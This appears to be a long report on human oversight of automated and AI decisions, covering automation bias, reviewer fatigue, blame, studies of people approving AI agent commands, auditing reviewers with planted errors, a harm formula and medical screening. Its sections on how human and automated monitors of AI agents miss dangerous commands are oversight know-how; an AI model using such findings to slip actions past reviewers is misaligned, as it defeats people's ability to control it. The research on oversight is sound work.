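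The clerk's attention will also fade if errors are rare. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic account of this problem in automated industrial plants, cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because they can copy out figures without taking them in. If the letting program gets one refusal in 200 wrong and the clerk reads forty a day, she meets one error a week, and a more accurate program would give her even less reason to stay alert.

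Reviewers' skills also fade. Bainbridge observed that an experienced operator who has only monitored a process for a long time may have become inexperienced, and that people remember knowledge poorly if they never use it. She worried that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. A tenant-screening clerk who has only ever approved scores may never have had to look for a forged reference, which a predecessor who chose tenants herself for ten years might recognise at once.

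Time pressure makes all this worse. Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). A clerk with thirty seconds per file will rely on the score because she doesn't have time to read anything else.

Even a rested, skilled clerk with plenty of time may have no information that the program lacks. Bainbridge wrote that when a computer makes the decisions because human judgement was not good enough, monitoring them is "an impossible task", since the person has no sound basis for rejecting any of them. If the clerk sees only the income, credit record and references that produced the score, she can do little more than weigh the same facts again, probably less consistently. To add anything, she needs another source of information, such as a telephone call to the applicant.

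### Blame without control

A reviewer who had little chance of catching an error may still take the blame for it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

Her first case is the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve then opened and jammed, so cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. No instrument directly showed the cooling water level either, so the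 operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that this explanation hid the part played by the control room's designers and by managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe. One famous accident cannot establish how often people are blamed in this way, but it illustrates the warning sign, which is a person whose responsibility is much greater than their control. The letting clerk would be in that position if the agency put her name on every refusal and gave her six seconds to read each file. So would the "responsible person" of an Argentine automated company if they had no power to stop its agents.

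Green reviewed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require. The policies can make matters worse by reassuring the public about flawed systems and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data, likewise warns that merely adding a human is unlikely to prevent harmful outcomes and should not become a way to deflect accountability.

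Green's conclusion depends on research from before 2022, much of it on simple risk scores. The underlying human weaknesses are probably much the same today, but we cannot infer from his review how well people oversee current AI agents.

### People and AI against the better of the two

The broadest set of experiments is in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. Each experiment measured how well people and the AI performed separately and together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as the letting clerk does.

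On average, combinations of people and AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is conventionally called a small effect. The combinations did beat people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, though the authors found signs that journals favour studies with that result.

The right comparison depends on which options are available. A hospital that isn't allowed to let software decide alone wants to know whether the software helps its doctors, and on average it does. A legislature considering whether to require a human should compare how well a human and the software decide together with how well the software decides alone.

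The average also hides a large difference between tasks. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One study in the set shows the pattern with the same design and similar participants:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
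| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. This would explain why participants improved on the AI's bird identifications but overruled some of its correct judgements about hotels.

All these experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate current models. If newer systems outperform people at more tasks, giving a human the final say will probably lower accuracy in more cases. The results also varied widely, and most came from tasks that researchers designed. An organisation should therefore measure how well its own reviewers perform rather than assume they match the average.

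### An experiment on discrimination

EU law also relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether it does. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of program to predict who would perform well. The "generic" kind took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" kind ignored both traits.

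In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each compared twelve pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. About a third worked alone, a third with the generic program and a third with the fair one. Everyone with a program could see how much each trait had counted in its recommendation. The researchers also told those with the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

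The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic, discriminatory one. Those working alone had slightly favoured women, but those using the generic program favoured men and were less likely to choose Italians. The fair program reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. These professionals had received a clear warning, so the result counts against any reading of Article 14 of the AI Act under which an on-screen warning is enough.

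But they often ignored the programs' recommendations. Even when one applicant's grade was clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. The authors therefore report algorithm aversion, an undue reluctance to follow a program, rather than automation bias. The two findings are compatible because a recommendation can shift a group's choices on average even if its members often ignore it. They may also ignore it for bad reasons, such as preferring applicants of their own nationality.

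The sums at stake were a few euros, and the programs were much simpler than current models. But the participants were professionals of the kind who would oversee such systems at work, and there is no obvious reason why a newer model would make them less biased.

### Reviewing AI agents

Experiments published in 2026 test people on the newer job of checking an agent that carries out many steps. The largest comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask for permission before running commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. To find out whether users were reading the requests, the company had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured.

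The reviewers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a detection rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode as a replacement for human approval, so it had an interest in this result. The testers were also in a test environment, where they would not have lost their own files by making a mistake. Some of the drop over a session may have occurred because people who click quickly see more requests, and so make up more of the later data. Still, these problems are unlikely to fully explain a detection rate as low as 13.6%. Willison (2026), in a comment on *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless, but points out that auto mode would still have missed 11%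 of the commands.

People also miss errors when they examine finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants completed programming tasks with an agent whose output could be correct, visibly broken or wrong in a way that did not show. Those who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and some found evidence of a defect but misread it.

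Showing people everything the agent did doesn't solve the problem either. Participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) missed small but important errors when they had a long record of the agent's steps. The researchers then built a display that set out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. An employer that judged the display by staff opinions would have overestimated how much it improved accuracy.

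*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and must supervise the agent while it works. Such supervision is reasonable where a step is hard to reverse, but Anthropic's figures suggest that asking for approval at every step is a poor way to provide it. Even so, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

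### What reviewers can still add

Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI working together lost accuracy when choosing among fixed options, but tended to do better than either alone when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks was 0.19 standard deviations and could have been due to chance, because it was based on only 34 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A clerk and a program may therefore write a better letter to a refused applicant together, even if the clerk doesn't improve the decision to refuse.

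A person can also catch kinds of errors that software misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traces who noticed mistakes in three experiments that a team of AI agents ran with a human. The human detected only 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. But the agents tended to find problems by reading code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. An article in The Parliament Magazine calling for mandatory tests of human oversight also describes child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice.

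Average accuracy can hide such contributions. Suppose a reviewer of 10,000 decisions wrongly changes fifty minor ones and corrects two that would each have made a family homeless. She has lowered accuracy but probably reduced harm. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail, where a rare error can do far more harm than a common one.

Other reasons for human review have little to do with accuracy. A refused applicant may want someone to hear her side, and a public body may owe citizens a decision that an official can answer for. These are good reasons to involve a person, but a token check satisfies neither, because a clerk who approves a refusal without opening the file hasn't considered the applicant's side and can't explain the decision any better than the program can.

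### Designing the reviewer's work

One way to counter automation bias is to have the clerk read the file and record whether she would accept the applicant, and why, before she sees the program's score. Green discusses this among the possible remedies. It gives the agency a record of her own judgement, but she must read every file in full, and the benefit disappears if she switches to the program's answer whenever they differ. The agency should therefore keep both her first and her final decision. Bainbridge proposed something similar to preserve skill, a short period of hands-on control in every shift. For the clerk, that could mean deciding five files a day without a score.

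Showing reviewers the program's confidence level is popular, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. The Parliament Magazine reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice. A display may still help with a particular task, but an organisation should test it before counting it as a safeguard.

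Uncertainty may be more useful for choosing which cases a person reads. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. In 10,000 cases, the second system would save 960 reviews, a difference that a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss.

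Selective review can miss cases where a program gives a wrong result with high confidence. If the letting agency's clerk reads only the files near the cut-off, she will never see the applicant whose score is very low because of someone else's debts. The agency should therefore have her read a random sample of the remaining files too, which also shows whether the selection is working.

The evidence on attention supports limiting reviewers' caseloads, although no study here gives a safe number of files per hour. Too many requests can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic describes "approval fatigue", which users could avoid by turning off all permission requests. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with those requests turned off, according to a later Anthropic article.

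Asking reviewers fewer, larger questions may work better. Claude Code's users rejected only 3% of requests to run a command, but 39% of the plans that the agent presented before starting work. Some of those rejections were surely matters of taste, so 39% is not the rate at which users catch errors. Still, the difference suggests that people think harder about a plan than about one command in a long series. The agency whose agent fills an empty flat could ask the clerk to approve the criteria for invitations before the agent writes to anyone, instead of asking for approval of each message.

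A second reviewer helps only by catching errors that the first misses. Anthropic's test allows a rough check of how often that happens, because people and auto mode judged the same 1,053 commands. Auto mode missed 116 of them, and people caught six of those. If their catches had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about sixteen. Adding a person would have raised the detection rate only from 89% to 89.6%. The X-ray experiments suggest that a second reviewer helps more when she examines different evidence. At the letting agency, one clerk could check the documents while another telephones the applicant, with neither knowing what the other has concluded.

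Finally, a reviewer needs real authority to reject a recommendation, and the organisation must want her to use it. In follow-up interviews and workshops, thirteen participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment said they saw their role as representing their employer. They were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even where these conflicted with their own view of fairness. A clerk whose bonus falls whenever a flat stands empty has formal authority but can lose money by using it. Authority alone is not enough, however. The professionals in the experiment could choose whomever they liked, and some favoured applicants like themselves. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation and for feedback on the outcomes of their decisions. The agency should provide both, and check the clerk's overrides for bias as it would check the program's refusals.

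### Auditing the review

The time reviewers spend on each case is the simplest thing to measure. If a file takes at least two minutes to read and reviewers average eight seconds, they can't be reading most files in full. Longer times prove less, because a reviewer may leave a file open while doing something else. The agency learns more if it also records which documents each reviewer opened and whether review times fall over the day.

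The override rate, the share of outputs that the reviewer changes, is just as easy to calculate but much easier to misread. If the program errs in one case out of a hundred, a perfect reviewer will change only 1% of its outputs. So the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's requests did not prove carelessness until the planted commands showed how little people noticed.

A higher rate of changed decisions doesn't prove good work either. In the AI Act example, 50 of the 1,000 decisions were wrong, and the clerk changed 49. Suppose a second clerk reviews the same files and also changes 49.

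| | First clerk | Second clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 | 2 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 19 | 47 |
| Override rate | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Detection rate | 60% | 4% |
| False override rate | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 39 | 95 |

The first clerk reduces the number of wrong decisions from 50 to 39, while the second nearly doubles it, but their override rates don't show this difference.

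To tell them apart, the agency has to know which decisions were wrong, and the most practical way to know is to plant errors. It can take old files whose correct outcome is certain, change the program's recommendation in some of them, and mix them all with the day's work. The clerks should know that such tests take place but not which files are involved, and the system must hold back any letter that a planted file would trigger. The best errors to plant are ones the program has actually made, such as those found on appeal, because obvious mistakes would make the reviewers look better than they are. The test also needs files with correct recommendations, since a clerk who rejected every recommendation would otherwise score 100%.

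A detection rate measured with planted errors is only an estimate. If reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors, the measured rate is 40%, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the true rate is probably between about 30% and 50%. With 400 planted errors and the same share caught, the range would narrow to between 35% and 45%. If reviewers caught four of only ten planted errors, the range would be roughly 15% to 70%, too wide to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

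Planting many errors to test reviewers changes the job. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A clerk who encounters an error in every tenth file will also be more watchful than one who encounters an error a week, so the test will overstate how well she normally catches errors. But if the agency plants one error in every 200 files and she reads 40 files a day, the test will take 500 working days to reach 100 errors.

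Anthropic avoided this by planting one command per session across more than a thousand people, which gives a good estimate for the group but very little information about any individual. An organisation with fifty reviewers can do the same and pool their results. The letting agency, with its single clerk, would have to accept either an imprecise estimate or a somewhat artificial test. In either case, it should spread the planted errors over the whole day, because a clerk who catches most of them at nine may miss nearly all of them by four.

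## How to decide whether a decision needs a human

An organisation that knows how many errors its reviewers catch, and how many correct decisions they spoil, can work out whether they do more good than harm. But a reviewer who never improves a decision may still be worth having if her job is to explain it or answer for it. The choice should therefore start with the purpose and come to the arithmetic later:

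1. Name the decision and what the person is for.
2. Ask whether a person should make the decision whatever the error rates.
3. Check how much time there is, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how bad the worst error would be, whether errors would repeat across many cases, and what a reviewer could know that the program does not.
4. If the person is there to correct errors, calculate whether review reduces harm.
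5. Choose a form of involvement.
6. Settle which changes would reopen the question.

The law sets a minimum, so the letting agency must keep any review that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. The agency can use this procedure to decide whether to do more, and a legislator can use it to decide what to require.

### What the person is for

"Letting flats" is too broad to count as a decision. Refusing an applicant, choosing whom to invite to a viewing and asking for a larger deposit are separate decisions, and the agency may need a person for one of them but not the others.

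Crootof, Kaminski and Price complain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that policymakers who want a human involved rarely say what that human should do. The paper distinguishes nine roles for the human. The table lists six of them and what the letting clerk would need to perform each.

| Role | What the clerk would need |
|---|---|
| Correcting errors | Evidence about the applicant and the power to change the outcome |
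| Taking over when the system fails | The skill to choose tenants without the program |
| Giving reasons | An understanding of how the program reached its result |
| Showing respect | Time to hear the applicant, and some influence on what happens to her |
| Answering for the outcome | Authority, information, judgement and time |
| Slowing the system down | The power to hold a decision back |

A person may also be there to help people use the system, to preserve a job, or just to show that someone has done something about the risks.

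One clerk can have several of these roles, but they require different powers. Crootof and colleagues point out that someone who only explains decisions needs to understand them but doesn't need the power to change them, while someone who corrects errors does. The agency may therefore employ a clerk just to explain refusals to applicants, as long as it does not count her as a safeguard against wrong refusals.

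Preserving jobs is a respectable aim, but professionals often defend their jobs by arguing that they catch errors. If everyone accepts that argument without testing it, nobody considers whether a better program would protect the public more. The agency should therefore write down its real reasons for requiring a human.

Correcting errors also covers several different tasks. The program may have a fact wrong, be biased against a group, or give a result that is sensible for most people but does not fit a particular person. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a program that estimates the risk of a treatment by assuming that the patient can have a blood transfusion. A doctor who knows that her patient refuses transfusions on religious grounds would adjust the estimate. An agency that tests its clerk only with misread payslips does not learn whether the clerk would notice a case like that.

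### Whether some decisions belong to people regardless of accuracy

According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed a right to have people with final authority review important decisions made by algorithms. Many governments have done so in ethics guidelines, which usually aren't binding. The law professor Yuval Shany describes such a right as emerging in international law. In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, a seminar abstract from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, he says that new human rights have been justified in the past by moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support.

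Political support alone is a poor guide to whether a decision needs a human. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, gave in to pressure from residents and stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) reports that the human decisions that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

Huq argues against a general right to a human decision. He notes that American courts promise people a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision. If a program makes fewer errors than people would, accuracy is a reason to use the program.

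Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only because one person looked into the result. Huq answers that under a right to review, some people whom the program had rightly refused would appeal too, some of them with false stories, and reviewers could not always tell the difference. Wealth and education would also influence who appealed. Each undeserved success would take a benefit that could have gone to someone who needed it.

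He supports this with evidence from American criminal justice. From 2005 the Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which had worked like a simple algorithm. The differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled. Predictions of reoffending also became less accurate when probation officers overrode risk scores. The probation finding is the better evidence because researchers can check who reoffended, but they can't observe the correct sentence. Still, it is hard to defend a prison term that depends on which judge hears the case.

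Other evidence, however, shows that people can improve on a bad enough program. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that accused people of fraud and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not check. If they didn't reply, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof and colleagues report that an audit found 93% of its accusations wrong when no human took part and 44% wrong when one did. The audit was not an experiment, so the two groups of cases may have differed. An error rate of 44% is also still terrible.

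Huq also doubts that human decisions respect people more than automated ones do. Someone who must describe their failings to a powerful stranger, who then ranks them in a minute, may find this more humiliating than being assessed by a program. He cites users of a therapy chatbot who found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. This is a good argument against requiring a human decision-maker for everyone, but a weaker one against a right to request one, because people who prefer the program could choose not to use that right.

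Critics of this approach think it measures the wrong thing. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reject the argument that human decisions are so flawed that replacing or assisting people with machines must be an improvement. They think deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that the debate over replacing judges with AI has focused on whether AI rulings would conform to the law and has neglected explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He does not conclude that AI could never properly replace a judge.

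Meliniotis (2026) asks in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* whether English law should enforce an AI system's ruling on a construction dispute if the parties agreed to be bound by it. He objects because he sees adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgement, so better technology would not change his view. His objection seems too strict for two companies that knowingly chose a quick ruling about money. It is far more convincing for a prison sentence, because the defendant never agreed to be judged by a machine.

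The two sides partly agree. Huq accepts that machine decisions are unsuitable where there is too little past data, where nothing measurable corresponds to what matters, or where the decision has an ethical component. They still disagree about how often decisions have an ethical component, and about whether a person must answer for the result even when a machine would have reached the same one.

An organisation should reserve a decision for a person if it depends on a value judgement that no later fact could prove right or wrong, and if it imposes something serious on someone who cannot avoid it. Sentencing meets both conditions, while predicting which sewers need maintenance, an example from Crootof and colleagues, meets neither. Whether a rental applicant will pay her rent is mostly a prediction, so the letting agency can assign it to a person or a program, whichever makes fewer errors.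 Whether to evict a tenant who fell behind on rent while she was in hospital is a value judgement, and a person should make it even if a program would be more consistent.

For decisions that machines can properly make, Huq tentatively proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one from a program that does not rely on flawed training data and meets the usual industry standards. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) call for an individual right to contest decisions in addition to such system-wide controls. Having both makes sense because an appeal can expose a fault that affects many other people, and because someone like Catherine Taylor needs an error corrected before the next version of the program.

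### What a reviewer could do in practice

A person can carry out her role only if she has time for it. Nevada planned a tool to read hearing transcripts and evidence in unemployment benefit disputes and recommend a ruling for a human referee to sign or revise. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee could not read a long transcript in five minutes, so she would mostly be judging whether the draft sounded right. An organisation should first measure how long a proper review takes and compare that with how long the decision can wait. If a system must act within a fraction of a second, people can only set its limits in advance and stop it when something goes wrong.

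If the organisation can undo a mistake cheaply, a person can review the decision after it is made. Organisations can often make mistakes cheaper to undo, though they tend to assume they can't. The letting agency could keep a flat free for two days after sending its refusals, so that an applicant who appealed successfully could still rent it. The lost rent may cost less than paying a clerk to read every file.

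The worst case needs a separate check because the calculation in the next step uses averages. Suppose the agency also uses a program to rank tenants' repair requests. The program could misrank a thousand reports of dripping taps without much harm, but it could cause serious harm by giving low priority to one report of a gas smell. A person should see every report that might involve gas, even if reviewing repair requests wastes money on average. If people could not reliably recognise such reports either, the agency should treat every doubtful one as urgent or not use the program for this task.

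Repeated errors need a person who can see the pattern across cases. Suppose an update makes the tenancy program misread payslips from one large employer, and it wrongly refuses 300 of that employer's staff. Clerks who review one file at a time and catch 40% of errors would leave 180 of them refused. A supervisor who sees refusals of that employer's staff jump in a single morning could stop the program and have the error corrected for all 300. People can repeat errors too, especially if they all follow the same bad guideline, but one program can repeat a mistake across thousands of cases before anyone notices.

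The last thing to check is whether the reviewer could have information beyond the program's data. If she has only the data the program already used, the agency would probably do better to spend her salary on more accurate records.

### Calculating whether review reduces harm

Review is worthwhile as a way of correcting errors if the harm it prevents is greater than the harm it causes plus its cost. For the average decision, this means:

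p·d·M > (1 − p)·f·W + c

- p is the system's error rate.
- d is the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct.
- f is their false override rate.
- M is the average harm of a missed error.
- W is the average harm of a wrong override.
- c is the cost of one review.

The left side is the harm that review prevents. A share p of the decisions is wrong, reviewers correct a share d of those, and each correction avoids harm M. On the right, a share 1 − p of the decisions is correct, reviewers spoil a share f of those, and each spoiled decision does harm W. Every reviewed case incurs the cost c, even if the reviewer changes nothing. M, W and c must be in the same unit, such as euros.

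In a hypothetical example, a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 2,000 wrong. Reviewers catch 40% of the errors but wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions. The same arithmetic applies to real figures.

| | No review | Every case reviewed | 10,000 least certain cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors among the reviewed cases | – | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 800 | 480 |
| Correct decisions spoiled | 0 | 980 | 88 |
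| Wrong decisions at the end | 2,000 | 2,180 | 1,608 |

Reviewing every decision makes the results worse, even though the reviewers are right 99% of the time when the system is right. The system makes 98,000 correct decisions, and the reviewers wrongly change 1% of them, or 980, which is more than the number of errors they catch. If they review only the 10,000 cases about which the system is least certain, the error rate among the cases they see is 12% instead of 2%, and with the same accuracy they fix more errors than they introduce.

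Counting errors treats them all as equally harmful. Suppose a wrong override costs €100 and a review costs €2. Reviewing every case then saves money only if a missed error does more than €372.50 of harm, while reviewing only the uncertain cases saves money once that harm exceeds €60. An organisation that does not want to put a price on harm can instead estimate how many times worse a missed error is than a wrong override. Ignoring the cost of review, reviewing every case in this example reduces harm if that ratio is above about 1.2. A bank, for instance, might accept several needlessly delayed transfers for each fraud it stops.

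The harm must include what other people lose. When few victims claim, liability is a weak incentive, and a letting agency that counts only the compensation it expects to pay will set M too low.

The gain from selective review depends on two assumptions. The first is that the system's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors. Even in the example, 800 errors are among the cases that nobody reads, so the organisation also needs to check a random sample of those. The second is that reviewers are as good at the uncertain cases as at the rest. Uncertain cases are often harder, so reviewers may wrongly change more of the correct decisions, but review would still reduce errors as long as they changed fewer than about 5.5% of them.

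Huq is sceptical even of a narrow scheme that lets only people who just miss a cut-off appeal to a human, because reviewers will also reverse correct refusals. An organisation can use the formula to test this concern. The false override rate may well be higher in appeals than in the example, because a reviewer who hears only the applicant's side is easier to mislead.

An organisation should use error-detection rates from its own staff and cases. A reviewer who caught as few errors as the testers in Anthropic's experiment would be worth paying for only if errors were common or very harmful.

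### Choosing the form of involvement

The answers lead to one of six forms, or to a combination of them.

| Form | Position of the person | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides | In the loop | The decision turns on values and imposes something serious, or there is too little data for a program |
| A person approves each case | In the loop | Errors do lasting harm, and reviewers have the time and evidence to catch them |
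| A person reviews selected cases | In the loop for those cases, out of it for the rest | The organisation can tell where most errors or the worst ones will be |
| A person monitors and can stop the system | On the loop | Approval would take too long, or errors come in runs that a supervisor can notice |
| A person hears appeals | Out of the loop when the system decides | The organisation can undo mistakes, and people know enough to complain |
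| People only audit | Out of the loop | Single errors do little harm, or reviewers would spoil more than they correct |

When a person decides, the program may gather information for her, but she should form her own view before she sees any recommendation. Where the person's role is to give reasons or show respect, it may be enough for a person to hear appeals, if that person has real power to change the outcome.

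The letting agency would probably use several forms of human oversight. A person would decide on evictions. For refusals, the clerk would read the files that the program marks as uncertain and a random sample of the others, and the agency would keep each flat free for two days while she hears appeals. A supervisor would watch for sudden changes in the refusal rate. Rent reminders would need only an occasional audit, because a tenant can correct a mistaken one with a phone call.

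Sometimes none of the six is good enough. If the worst error is unacceptable and cannot be undone, and reviewers cannot catch it, adding a person gives false comfort. The organisation must limit what the system may do, for example by capping the amount it can spend, or not use it for that decision.

### Whether a sector is too coarse a unit

Legislators often regulate by sector, but a reasonable objection is that decisions within a sector vary widely. A hospital might use AI both to order bed linen and to recommend surgery. A single rule for all hospital decisions would either waste doctors' time on linen orders or leave surgical decisions with dangerously little human oversight.

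The objection is right that the organisation ultimately has to answer the questions for each decision, and sometimes for different groups of people affected by it. But sectors are still a useful starting point, because decisions in the same sector tend to share a regulator, a body of law, a typical kind of harm and a supply of trained reviewers. Crootof and colleagues include all of these in the context that regulators should consider. They note, for example, that a doctor can do different things from the driver of a car.

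Very specific rules also have drawbacks. A regulator cannot write one for every decision, and a company that wants to avoid review can split a sensitive decision into several steps that look harmless. A workable compromise is for the law to set a default for a sector and let organisations depart from it for a particular decision if they have evidence to justify it. This puts the burden of proof on the organisation, which has the data.

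### Keeping the answer up to date

Rules on human review can also become outdated as systems improve. The reviewers in the example catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 1% of correct decisions, so having them review every case reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 2.4% of the time. If a new version cut the system's error rate from 2% to 0.5%, it would make 500 errors in 100,000 decisions. The same reviewers would correct 200 of those errors but wrongly change 995 correct decisions, leaving 1,295 wrong instead of 500. They would probably do even worse, because people become less attentive as errors become rarer.

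A law that requires approval of every case would lock in this result. A better rule would set the test rather than the outcome, for instance by requiring review wherever it measurably reduces harm. Systems can also get worse, when an update introduces a fault or the people they are used on change. The organisation should therefore repeat the calculation after every significant update or change in what it uses the system for, and whenever complaints or audits show an unexpected rise in errors.

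Some principled arguments for requiring a human decision will last longer than others. Huq wrote in 2020 that he saw no reason to think machines could make decisions with an ethical element in the foreseeable future. Language models now write moral arguments on request, so a rule based only on that inability would already be open to challenge. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may eventually stop preferring human decisions and call for AI ones instead. A rule based on the principle that someone must answer for a prison sentence is more durable, since it does not depend on how well a model performs or how comfortable people are with it.

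A weakness of flexible rules is that the organisation saving money on reviewers usually also measures the error rate. Someone with no financial stake in the result should draw the sample and judge the cases. A random sample of 1,000 decisions is large enough to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 0.5%, because an auditor would expect to find about 20 errors at the higher rate and about five at the lower, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Showing that a very rare and very serious error has become rarer would take far more cases, so where one mistake could kill someone, a good audit result is not enough to justify removing the reviewer.

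## Medicine

Medical software makes or prepares decisions about screening, diagnosis, prescribing and insurance coverage, which need different amounts of human involvement. In each, one kind of mistake usually does more harm than the opposite one. If a screening program raises a false alarm, a specialist examines the patient and corrects the error, but if it wrongly clears her, nobody looks again until her next appointment. Wrongly refusing insurance coverage can harm the patient, while wrongly approving it only costs the insurer money. A hospital or insurer should therefore consider which outcomes a person reviews, as well as whether a person is involved.

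### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, and doctors can prevent much of the resulting blindness if they find the damage early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program called IDx-DR to detect this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. Staff at a family doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the program returns either a referral to an eye specialist or advice to be screened again in 12 months, according to Retinal Physician's *FDA approves first AI device to detect diabetic retinopathy*.

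*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Ordinary staff took the photographs after four hours of training. An outside reading centre graded separate, better images taken by expert photographers, and the researchers could compare the two results for 819 participants. The program flagged 173 of the 198 people who had more than mild disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it flagged) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of the others whom it cleared) was 90.7%. Both figures beat targets set in advance. The outside grading is especially valuable because some of the authors worked for the manufacturer.

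The program wrongly cleared 25 people. But Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who examined patients directly found only 33% to 73% of cases by the same standard. They also report that fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended, so for many patients the alternative to the program is no examination. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial among young people with diabetes in which every participant offered autonomous AI screening completed it.

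According to the FDA's summary, IDx-DR is authorised only for adults with diabetes who have no retinopathy diagnosis, works with only one camera model, and must be ordered by a physician. It does not screen for other eye diseases. In the trial, it gave negative results to six people with a possible sign of glaucoma and 13 with possible signs of macular degeneration, which a specialist might have noticed. Clinics should therefore tell patients that a negative result does not mean their eyes are healthy.

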